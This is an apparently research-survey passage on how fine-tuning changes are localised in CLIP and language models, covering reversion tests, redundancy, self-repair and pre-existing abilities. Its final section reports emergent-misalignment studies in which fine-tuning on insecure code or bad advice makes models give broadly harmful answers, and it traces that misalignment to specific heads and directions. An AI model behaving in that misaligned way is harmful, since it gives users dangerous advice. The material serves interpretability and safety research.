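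High overlap is almost unavoidable when both hybrids are very accurate. On Charts, the MLP updates corrected nearly all the base model's errors, so they were bound to correct most of those that VO corrected. If the two sets of corrections had been independent, both hybrids would have corrected 77 per cent of the errors, just below the actual 79. On Aircraft, independence would have given about 14 per cent, but the actual figure was 25, so the hybrids agreed much more than chance would predict. But some aircraft are easier to recognise than others, and two unrelated methods would both tend to get the easy ones right. The Aircraft hybrids also gave the same wrong answer on 448 of the base model's 1,379 errors, more than the 345 that both corrected.

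Liao and colleagues call this overlap in recovered behaviour "operational redundancy". Under their summary criterion, two groups must each recover a substantial share of the gain, and reverting either one must lower accuracy by no more than 5 points. VO and the MLP meet it on Charts, EuroSAT and Flowers102 with the larger model. The Flowers102 case is borderline, since reverting the MLP lowered accuracy by 4.95 points, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 6. The word "operational" matters because the tests compare answers and cannot show whether the two hybrids reach them by the same internal computation.

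### Removing directions by their meaning

The study also tests whether a readable description of a weight change identifies something the model uses. The descriptions come from a method introduced in *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026). The method uses singular value decomposition to split a head's combined value-output matrix into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from the residual stream and one that it writes back. CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so the direction a head writes can be compared with the vectors for words and phrases. One direction in a late layer matched phrases such as "pink red" and "red telephone".

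Gentile and colleagues also applied the method to the weight changes from fine-tuning. After CLIP was fine-tuned on flowers, the main directions of change matched phrases such as "alpine flowers", and a language model judged most of the directions related to the task. The directions of the full weight matrices hardly changed, which suggests that fine-tuning made small adjustments to features CLIP already had.

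Liao and colleagues looked for task-related directions in the changes to each head. Starting from the model that kept only the VO updates, they deleted those directions from the heads' output matrices. They compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions in the same heads. Deleting the selected directions did more damage in all five settings. The additional loss of recovery was 0.74 on EuroSAT, 0.37 on Charts, 0.18 on Flowers102 with the smaller model, 0.10 on Aircraft and 0.08 on Flowers102 with the larger one. Only EuroSAT met their target of eliminating at least half of what VO had recovered. Flowers102 on the larger model had the most heads with task-related directions, 74 out of 96, but the smallest effect.

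Deleting a direction removes more than reverting a change does, because it also removes what the base model wrote in that direction. On Charts, the tuned heads wrote about 28 times as strongly along the selected directions as the fine-tuning changes did. Deleting selected directions from the fully tuned EuroSAT model lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, whereas reverting the entire VO update lowered it by only 1.0. Most of the damage must therefore come from losing what the base model already had. Random deletions remove base-model content too, but probably less of what the task relies on, so they don't fully control for this loss.

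The evidence that the descriptions identify particular concepts is also weak. On Charts, Liao and colleagues tested whether deleting the directions for certain patterns hurt those patterns at least twice as much as others. It did not for any of the six patterns they could test. Deleting 56 directions from the fully tuned Charts model lowered the score by 2.9 points, while a similar deletion in the VO-only model lowered it by about 31 points more than random deletion did. As with whole components, deletion reduced the score much less when the rest of the update was in place.

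### Other models and training methods

All five settings use CLIP and train it the same way. Fine-tuning more layers or using a different learning rate might divide the useful changes differently. Except on Charts, the reversion results come from one training run per setting. Even on Charts, reverting VO lowered accuracy by 2.9 points in another version of the model, ViT-B/32. Liao and colleagues designed the loss, margin and random-subset comparisons after seeing the accuracy results, so these comparisons don't test predictions made in advance.

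In some language models, the two tests agree more closely. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied RankLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to rank documents by how well they answer a query. They kept or reverted the attention updates in single heads, single layers and groups of six consecutive layers. Layers 10 to 18 appeared most important in both tests. Changing one head rarely altered the ranking, so they also measured the gap in score between relevant and irrelevant documents.

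Keeping the attention updates in six of these middle layers improved the ranking score by more than 0.4, out of a total gain of 0.71. But Perlman and colleagues left the MLP updates on throughout and measured the improvement from the base model, so the 0.4 includes whatever the MLP updates achieve on their own. The share due to the middle layers could be much smaller. The omission test avoids this problem because it compares each hybrid with the fully tuned model.

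Reverting the updates did much more damage in *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), which compares two general language models with versions specialised in medicine. On 1,810 multiple-choice questions, specialisation raised accuracy by 8.5 points for MedGemma, built on Gemma, and by 4.5 points for HuatuoGPT-o1, built on Qwen. Reverting the MLP updates left 36% of the gain in the Gemma pair and 29% in the Qwen pair. Keeping only the MLP updates recovered 70% and 102% of the gain, respectively.

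The Qwen figures need some caution. The attention and MLP matrices together make up the whole update under study, so reverting the attention changes should produce the same model as keeping only the MLP changes. Both gave 0.70 in the Gemma pair, but in the Qwen pair reverting attention gave 0.76 and keeping only the MLP gave 1.02. The paper does not explain this difference of about 22 questions.

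The MLP updates in these models come closer to passing both tests than any component in the CLIP study, but they are also most of the update. In the Qwen pair they account for 87 per cent of the parameters in the matrices studied. Random parts of the update with as many parameters as the MLP recovered more than it did on average, 0.81 in the Gemma pair and 1.12 in the Qwen pair. When *Beyond Endpoint Gains* instead matched the random parts by total size of change, they recovered 0.56 and 1.10, and the MLP outperformed them only in the Gemma pair. A component can therefore be largely sufficient, and removing it can greatly weaken the behaviour, simply because it contains most of what fine-tuning changed.

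## Why can a part be sufficient without being necessary?

On the financial charts, two parts of the update that shared no weights each recovered nearly the whole gain, so reverting either one did little. Fine-tuning may have stored the skill twice, since several layers can learn the same thing, but other explanations are possible. The score may count an answer as correct when only half the update is in place, or later layers may make up for whatever the researcher reverts. The base model may also have had the ability already, in which case a small change to almost any part of it could bring the ability out.

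### Thresholds

Suppose the base model's margin on an image is −2, and any margin above zero gives the right answer. Part A of the delta adds 3 and part B adds 4.

| Model | Margin | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| base | −2 | no |
| base plus A (tuned minus B) | 1 | yes |
| base plus B (tuned minus A) | 2 | yes |
| tuned | 5 | yes |

If we score only whether the answer is right, either part alone recovers the full gain, and reverting either one loses none of it. If we score the margin instead, A alone recovers 3/7 of the gain and reverting it loses 3/7; for B, both fractions are 4/7. The two parts' contributions to the margin add, so the redundancy comes entirely from scoring answers as right or wrong.

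The amount of apparent redundancy across a test set depends on how difficult the images are. Suppose A and B add 3 and 4 to every margin. If the base margins are spread evenly between −4 and 0, A alone corrects three-quarters of the images and B alone corrects all of them, so their recoveries add up to 1.75. If the base margins are spread evenly between −7 and 0, A corrects 3/7 and B corrects 4/7. Their recoveries add up to exactly 1, and reverting either part loses the same share of images that the part corrects alone. The same update looks redundant on the easier images because it adds 7 to margins that need at most 4.

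A researcher who knows only whether the hybrids' answers were right or wrong can still look for this effect by sorting the test images by their base margins. If a threshold explains the redundancy, the redundancy should shrink on the hardest images. The CLIP results fit this explanation, since most of the overlap between components disappeared when Liao and colleagues measured margins.

The margin can also mislead, because it compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, which may differ from one hybrid to the next. The margins may therefore not add up even if the scores for each class do. Measuring the gap between the correct class and one fixed wrong class avoids this.

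### Layers that learn the same thing

Fine-tuning usually adjusts many layers at once, and no step in the procedure assigns a skill to only one of them. The residual stream is a running sum, so the final state at a token is

xₙ = x₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

The slope of the loss with respect to one layer's contribution is therefore

∂L/∂cₖ = ∂L/∂xₙ + (the effect of cₖ through later layers).

The first term is the same for every layer. If raising the score for "Boeing" would lower the loss, gradient descent pushes every trainable layer towards raising it, and any layer whose input contains the relevant information can learn to do so.

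Two layers that share the work of a fine-tuning update can each become sufficient if training continues after the answer is correct. Suppose each layer adds one adjustable number to a margin that starts at −2. The loss has the same slope with respect to both numbers, so they grow equally. When the margin reaches zero, each layer has supplied 1 of the 2 points needed, and neither would be enough alone. Training with cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the margin after that. With two classes, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin is 1 minus the probability of the correct class, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and still about 0.05 at a margin of 3. If training continues until the margin is 5, each layer has supplied 3.5 points, and either one alone would lift the margin to 1.5, so neither is necessary.

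Longer training could thus turn two parts that produce the behaviour only together into two parts that are each sufficient. Repeating the retention and reversion tests on checkpoints saved during fine-tuning would show whether this happens.

In this example the two contributions add, so the margin still shows no overlap. Duplication would show up on the margin too only if some later component responds little to a second copy of the signal. For example, an attention head might already place nearly all its weight on the right token after one layer has marked it, so a second mark would make almost no difference.

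Some evidence suggests that different parts of a model produce similar outputs. In the CLIP model tuned on charts, Liao and colleagues compared the task-related directions of change in different heads. The average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was 0.175, where 1 means the same line and unrelated directions would give roughly 0.03. The heads' changes therefore overlapped more than chance would predict, although most of each direction was not shared. Some similarity was inevitable because they had selected directions that matched financial terms.

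However, layers do not always write in similar directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention blocks tended to write in similar directions, but each MLP block tended to write against both the MLP block and the attention block before it. These measurements cover everything a layer writes in a finished model, so they show that layers can share directions but not that fine-tuning changes do.

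In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how a small language model completes one kind of sentence, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argue that gradient descent is unlikely to select fully redundant modules. They think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers test only a small part of what a model was trained on. For example, two parts of a delta might be interchangeable on clean, computer-drawn charts but behave differently on scanned ones, so a wider test set may show that both are needed.

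### Compensation during the run

Later layers use the output of earlier layers, so the effect of disabling a component depends partly on how the rest of the network changes in response. Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. On average, the logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one.

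Wang and colleagues found three heads that copied the right name to the end of the sentence, and called them Name Movers. They disabled all three by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and the researchers picked out the eight most influential. Four of these backup heads closely resembled Name Movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two mainly copied the wrong one, at least before the knockout.

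#### Measuring the response

*The Hydra Effect* took its name from the mythical creature that grows new heads when it loses one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They disabled one layer's attention or MLP block at a time by substituting its output on other prompts. Then they compared two quantities:

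- the direct effect, which is how much the block's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer if every other block's output stays fixed;
- the total effect, which is how much that logit falls when the later blocks can respond.

The total effect of disabling a block was usually smaller than its direct effect, whereas it should usually have been larger if later blocks depended on the disabled one. In one example, disabling the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention blocks hardly changed. The response was strongest in the middle layers, where later blocks restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

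Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text rather than whole blocks on selected prompts. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that is not lost when the head is disabled. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They tested several families of models, in most cases on a million tokens, and examined each head on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and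 varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda also investigated why a later head can take over when an earlier one is disabled. In other kinds of text, GPT-2's backup heads move names even when every head is intact. They also start doing so on Wang and colleagues' sentences if they receive the state that the Name Movers normally read. Perhaps several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it removes the cue that would have prompted the others. However, Rushing and Nanda report informally that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

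The most recent evidence comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just written. When they varied the strength of one layer's contribution from zero to double before passing it to the next layer, the cancellation grew almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing contribution instead of against it, especially early in the network. They warn that such extreme edits put a model in states it never normally reaches. They found no such cancellation between layers in GPT-2, so this effect doesn't explain the backup heads there.

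#### Repair without a replacement

Some self-repair occurs without another component replacing the disabled one. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP blocks that lower the logit of the preferred answer in proportion to how much earlier layers raised it. Suppose a head raises a logit by 10 and an MLP then lowers it by 7. Disabling the head lowers the final logit by 3 instead of 10, because the MLP no longer has an increase to offset. The measured self-repair is 7, even though nothing has replaced the head. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the response was most predictable at layer 23, where almost all of it came from such MLP blocks.

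This sort of erasure cannot by itself make a part of a delta sufficient but unnecessary. If the 10 points come from changed weights in the head, and fine-tuning did not alter the MLP, then grafting those weights onto the base model leads the MLP to remove 7 points there too, as it does in the tuned model. Retention therefore gains 3 points and reversion loses 3. If fine-tuning had also strengthened the MLP's response, retention would gain more than reversion loses, because the MLP would remove less of the head's effect in the base model than in the tuned one.

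Normalisation produces another kind of repair. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final state by that state's overall size. Removing a head's output often makes the state smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's logit as

change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × direct effect,

where S and S′ are the sizes before and after, and the head's substitute output is assumed to contribute nothing. If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 per cent difference in size has hidden more than half of the head's effect. By their rough estimate, normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. But this final rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it cannot change which answer comes first.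 It may disguise a loss measured in logits, but it does not explain why accuracy survives a reversion.

#### From disabled outputs to restored weights

All these experiments changed activations rather than weights in trained models. Most replaced a component's output with an average or with its output on other text, while Patrawala and colleagues rescaled a layer's contribution. Reverting a fine-tuning change is usually a much smaller intervention. The component still processes the right input, with weights that may differ only slightly from the tuned ones, and may still perform much of its previous function. A figure such as 70 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much compensation would follow a reversion.

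The general mechanism also applies here, because every layer after the reverted one recomputes its output, and some may compensate for the missing update. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their CLIP models, but they measured only the final answers, which is not enough to distinguish compensation from duplicated learning.

After a reversion, the base model's own components can't compensate without help from the remaining changes, a limit that doesn't apply to ordinary ablation. If a backup head in the base model could supply the new behaviour whenever the changes in S were missing, the base model would already show that behaviour, because it has none of those changes. It doesn't, so the backup must need something from the rest of the delta. For example, fine-tuning might have changed an early layer so that it produces a "reply in German" signal. A tuned head normally acts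 on the signal, and an unchanged head acts on it if the tuned one doesn't. The behaviour that survives the reversion then depends on both the remaining changes and the base model's original components.

### Ability the base model already had

A very small change can produce a complex behaviour if the base model already has most of the abilities that behaviour requires. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied a task that requires keeping track of objects. A prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ends with "Box F contains the". The base model, Llama-7B, scored 66 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent expected from guessing among the seven objects. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, each scored 82 per cent, although their training data had nothing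 to do with boxes.

Prakash and colleagues identified 72 attention heads in the base model that matched the whole model's score of 66 per cent when the outputs of all other heads were replaced with averages. These heads fall into groups that work in sequence. Some find the position of the relevant object in the text, some pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group, the Value Fetchers, uses it to look up the object. The same heads had the same functions in the tuned models, where they scored 73 and 72 per cent with the other heads' outputs averaged. Random sets of the same size scored at most 1 per cent.

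Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism rather than building a new one. They report that the original 72 heads account for 88 or 89 per cent of the tuned model's total score, but most of that score was there before fine-tuning. Of the 16 points gained, those heads account for 6 or 7, about two-fifths. When they searched the tuned models afresh, they found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. The extra heads did the same kinds of work. So the base model already had the method for solving the task, but much of the improvement involved heads outside the original set.

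Copying the outputs of the tuned models' Value Fetcher heads into the base model, with both models run on the same prompts, was enough to raise the base model to the tuned models' accuracy. The base model can therefore use what the tuned heads produce. But the important weight changes may be in earlier parts of the model, because these heads come last in the sequence and their outputs reflect every change before them.

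In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) make the stronger claim that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top, which can make it seem that a capability has changed. When they fine-tuned further on a task for which a hidden capability was useful, the model began using it again after only a few steps. Relearning it from nothing would presumably have taken longer. Prakash and colleagues note that these were controlled experiments on models made with a tool called tracr, whereas their own work used established language models. It is therefore less certain how far the wrapper account applies to large models.

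Some newer results also suggest that, for certain behaviours, the base model already has the ability it needs. In Loos and Eberle's experiment, a base model replied in German from a tuned model's cache, so it must already have been able to write German. Liao and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on charts barely moved the main directions of its attention matrices. The overlap of the eight leading directions before and after was 0.9993, where 1 means no change. But the base model could not name most of the patterns before fine-tuning, so the small change in its weights does not show that it already had that ability.

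If the model already had an ability before fine-tuning, a sufficient subset of the update explains why the model now uses that ability, but not how the ability works. For example, changing a few thousand parameters might make a model answer medical questions in German, but those changes would not contain its knowledge of medicine or German.

If a model already had an ability before fine-tuning, a small part of the delta can be sufficient to turn it on. But the behaviour survives that part's removal only if something else in the delta also turns the ability on. This is more likely when a small change is enough, because training pushes many layers towards the same behaviour and each may learn enough to turn the ability on.

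### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations may apply to a single update. Three further measurements help to separate them. One is to compare, on a continuous score, how much of the behaviour the part restores on its own with how much is lost when the part is reverted. Another is to record how much each remaining component adds to the answer before and after the reversion. The last is to look for other ways of getting the behaviour from the base model, such as a prompt with a few worked examples or a brief fine-tune on unrelated data.

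| Explanation | Recovery and cost on a continuous score | Remaining components after reversion | Other ways to get the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | equal | add what they did before | not expected |
| Duplicated learning | cost is lower if a later component needs the signal only once, otherwise equal | write the same signal as before | not expected |
| Compensation | cost is lower | at least one adds more than before | not expected |
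| Existing ability | either | either | prompts or unrelated updates also work |

A researcher can measure compensation directly by running the reverted model twice, once normally and once with the outputs of all later components held at their values in the tuned model. If the behaviour weakens more in the second run, the later components were making up for some of the loss. The researcher must then check whether any of them contributes more than before or only erases less, because less erasure reduces the measured loss without replacing what was removed.

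A failed prompt is weak evidence that the base model lacks an ability, since a better prompt might have worked. When a brief fine-tune succeeds, the same few steps could have taught the behaviour from scratch. The researcher should therefore compare how fast the model learns the behaviour with how fast it learns a control task that is equally difficult and that it is unlikely to have seen before.

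## How localised are emergent misalignment and other behaviours learned by language models?

Emergent misalignment is a hard case for localisation because the training data and the resulting behaviour seem to have little in common. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Roughly 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were harmful, and 50 per cent of the later GPT-4.1's.

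Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Their "model organisms" are fairly small open models fine-tuned to be misaligned, which serve as simple examples of the effect. The training sets include harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Later studies often reuse these datasets and a similar scoring method, in which a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

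### What a rank-one adapter shows

Turner and colleagues also found that a rank-one adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, is enough to misalign a model. It changes the output of one weight matrix by

s (a · h) b,

where h is the input, a and b are lists of trained numbers, and s is a fixed scale. The adapter can only push the output along a single line, b, and the input sets the strength and sign of the push. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with one such adapter, trained on risky financial advice, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

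The adapter is the whole update here, so showing that the update causes the misalignment also shows that a change this small is sufficient for it. The result also suggests that the base model already had most of what it needed to write harmful answers, since a change along a single direction could hardly contain bad advice on many subjects. But the researchers fixed the adapter's size before training, so, as with training only the biases, success doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning would store the behaviour.

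In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. About 22 per cent of the model's answers to eight general questions were then misaligned. When they kept only the leading directions of the finished update, the rate of misaligned answers rose steadily as they kept more directions, up to 256, and levelled off near the rate for the full update. The rate for a model trained on good medical advice stayed close to zero however many directions they kept.

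This retention test on weights suggests that full fine-tuning spread the behaviour over many directions, even though a rank-one adapter can produce it. However, discarding directions also makes the update smaller, so part of the rise may come from the update getting larger as more directions are kept. The result also comes from only one training run for each kind of advice.

### The same data with a different training method

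Fine-tuning on insecure code gave a very different result from fine-tuning on medical advice. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with a rank-32 LoRA adapter, 3.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning on the same data. They also trained matching models on secure code as a control, and only the LoRA models showed a clear difference between the two kinds of code. The contrast held across four training seeds.

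Full fine-tuning did teach the model the task, at least partly, since its rate of insecure code rose from 3 per cent early in training to about 11 per cent at the end. The medical results show that full fine-tuning can also produce emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt did not train a LoRA adapter on medical advice at this size, so their comparison of methods covers only insecure code.

Among the LoRA adapters, the smallest caused the most misalignment. The last column below leaves out answers that were incoherent or consisted of code, because models trained on code often reply to ordinary questions with code.

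| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter is too constrained to learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general "persona" that the model already has and that helps a little with the task. A larger update, on this account, can learn the habit itself. As evidence, they found that LoRA moved the model's internal states slightly towards a direction associated with misaligned answers, whereas full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. But full fine-tuning on secure code also moved them away, so the movement away reflects the method rather than the insecure code.

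The pattern may also be peculiar to this model. Misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every LoRA rank, and Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that another group misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code. A claim that the full update causes a behaviour therefore applies only to a particular training run. Insecure code can cause broad misalignment in one run but not in another that used the same model and data.

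### Replacing five attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir looked for attention heads that contribute to misalignment in three rank-32 LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on a different kind of bad advice. To find a direction associated with misalignment, they took 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer, and averaged the difference between the model's internal states on the two answers. They then copied the output of one tuned head at a time into the base model and measured how far the state at layer 23 moved towards that direction. They ranked 368 heads by this movement and kept the top five for each model.

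In the main test, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each tuned model's five heads with the base model's while the tuned model wrote its answers. They compared the results with those from replacing ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the original five. In a separate test, they patched all five tuned heads into the base model together.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
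|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, tuned model (%) | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Five chosen heads replaced (%) | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Random heads replaced, average (%) | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |
| Full shift towards the direction, base to tuned | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Shift from patching the five heads into the base model | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Shift from patching in one random set | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

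In every model, replacing the chosen heads reduced misaligned answers more than replacing any of the ten random sets. It did not make the answers less coherent, so garbled text doesn't explain the drop. But each percentage is based on only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. For the medical model, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 to 20.2. The advantages for the other two models, 42.8 and 31.5 points, are much more certain. The nine prompts also seem to elicit more misalignment than most. On 168 other prompts, the three tuned models gave misaligned answers 27, 35 and 27 per cent of the time.

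Patching the five heads into the base model restored about 22, 48 and 52 per cent of the full shift in cosine similarity, measured at the last token of ten prompts. The fall in misaligned answers was measured by counting harmful answers, so comparing the two results cannot show that the heads are more necessary than sufficient. Haseeb and Tahir did not report how often the patched base model wrote harmful answers, so whether the five heads are sufficient for the behaviour remains untested.

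The necessity result is also about signals rather than weights, because the heads' outputs carry the effects of weight changes in earlier layers. The experiment supports the claim that much of the misaligned behaviour depends on signals that pass through these heads.

#### Do the three models share a mechanism?

Three of the top five heads, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, were the same in all three models, which is far more overlap than chance would produce. Haseeb and Tahir then swapped these heads' outputs between models and measured the relative probability of fixed misaligned and aligned answers. Outputs from another model had 0.59 to 1.19 times the effect of the model's own. The heads therefore seem to pass on similar signals, at least when the text is fixed in advance.

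Drake and Eberstadt found less in common when they compared the directions themselves. Internal states vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. After correcting for this, they found a cosine similarity of 0.27 between the directions for insecure code and medical advice, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs among their four datasets. Directions from repeated training on the same code data had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise doesn't explain the low figures. Without the correction, the financial and sports directions had a similarity of 0.57 instead of 0.04. The two studies' results may differ because their models differ in size and training method, or because the same heads carry partly different signals after different training.

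### Transplanting and removing a direction

A direction can be tested without singling out any attention head. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from a model that fine-tuning on insecure code had misaligned, and added it to the internal states of another model that shared only its pretraining. This raised the share of misaligned answers from the second model from 0.6 to 3.6 per cent. A random direction of the same strength gave 0.9 per cent, and a direction associated with sentiment gave 0.4 per cent.

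Averaged over three training seeds, the misalignment direction produced misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. A fourth seed produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction. The direction is therefore sufficient to cause some misalignment in a model that never had the harmful fine-tuning, but the effect is small.

To test necessity, they used the model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which had more misalignment to remove. Deleting the model's own direction from a band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent without making the text less coherent. Deleting a random direction or the one obtained from insecure code had no such effect. About half the behaviour therefore depended on the model's own direction in those layers. Deleting that direction from every layer reduced misaligned answers to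 3.1 per cent but also made the answers less coherent.

Both results concern the model's internal states as it runs. Many different weights could contribute to the same direction, so neither result identifies which part of the delta is responsible. Another experiment shows that the direction and the update are only loosely connected. While fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt pushed its internal states away from the misalignment direction. The final rate of misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 per cent. They think training overcompensated for the push. In a similar test with insecure code, pushing towards the direction during training did not produce misalignment.

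### What the misalignment scores measure

Superficial features of the training data can change how a model appears to gain or lose misalignment. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment after only 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the second round did misalign the model. The difference in length explains the model's apparent resistance to further misalignment. It does not explain the original misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced.

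Turner and colleagues reported a sharp turn in the adapter's direction around the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues also saw a turn, at about step 200 in the first phase of training, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases.

The prompt's format also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. In one comparison by Drake and Eberstadt, a LoRA model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.8 per cent of the time in the plain format used for training, but 2.1 per cent in the model's usual chat format. Studies also differ in their test questions and in how strictly they judge coherence, so their rates are hard to compare.

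Localisation could mistakenly pick out a part of the update that affects the length or format of the answers rather than their harmfulness. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may include differences in content or style. A control fine-tune matched for length and format would help detect this problem, especially if researchers ran the same search for important heads on it.

### Locating a behaviour by token position

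A language model processes its prompt before it writes an answer, and fine-tuning can affect either stage. Loos and Eberle separated the two by swapping KV caches between the base and tuned models, the method that made a base model reply in German. Giving the base model the tuned model's cache tests whether the tuned processing of the prompt is sufficient for the behaviour. Giving the tuned model the base model's cache tests whether that processing is necessary, and also shows how much of the behaviour the tuned answer-writing produces alone.

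Loos and Eberle trained three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 tasks and sorted the results by these two tests.

| | Tuned model relies on its own cache | Tuned model doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is sufficient in the base model | replying in German, refusing, writing in lower case, misalignment, agreeing with false claims, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen) | step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
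| Cache is not sufficient | misalignment on the Qwen models, if the last prompt token is left out | extracting records, parsing sentences, converting spelling to pronunciation |

Broadly, habits and attitudes depended on how the model processed earlier text, while new skills depended on the fine-tuned weights being present as it generated its response. The division was imperfect, since pronunciation transferred partly through the cache and the lower-case habit transferred only halfway in one Qwen model.

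The Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time, and the base model never did. When the base model used the tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer generated so far, it gave misaligned answers 4.8 per cent of the time, about two-thirds of the full effect. The last prompt token made a large difference. In general, the influential tokens were ones that appeared in every training example, such as those that mark the start of the model's turn. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can store an instruction-like signal at these positions.

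These tests support sufficiency and necessity claims about *when* the tuned weights act, but not about which weights matter.

#### Choosing weights and positions together

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) selects components and token positions together. At each token, the method can use tuned weights in some components and base weights in others, and this selection can change at the next token. An ordinary mask makes one choice for each weight or component and keeps it for every token. The model computes each signal from the chosen weights, so the method doesn't overwrite information from earlier layers, whereas activation patching does.

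They used it to find where models retrieve facts learned during fine-tuning. They trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 1,000 invented films with real actors, then gave them prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

Using tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all the tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. As a set, the two places are therefore both sufficient and necessary. Nief and colleagues suggest that the model can retrieve the fact in two ways, by attaching information about the film to the actor's name when it reads the name, or by recalling that information just before it answers.

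In some cases, one route was enough. Recall at the last token was much stronger in the Gemma and Llama models than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Using base weights at the last token alone reduced accuracy almost to zero in every model except GPT-2 XL. The fine-tuned weights at that token were therefore necessary in the other three models, while GPT-2 XL had another way to use information attached to the actor's name.

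To narrow down which components are involved in recall, they compared two fine-tuned models. Both had learned to answer questions about co-stars, but only one had seen the facts in the direction that the test required. The direction matters because a model that has learned "A starred with B" often cannot complete "B starred with". Like the control fine-tune described earlier, this comparison separates the fact from the format of the task.

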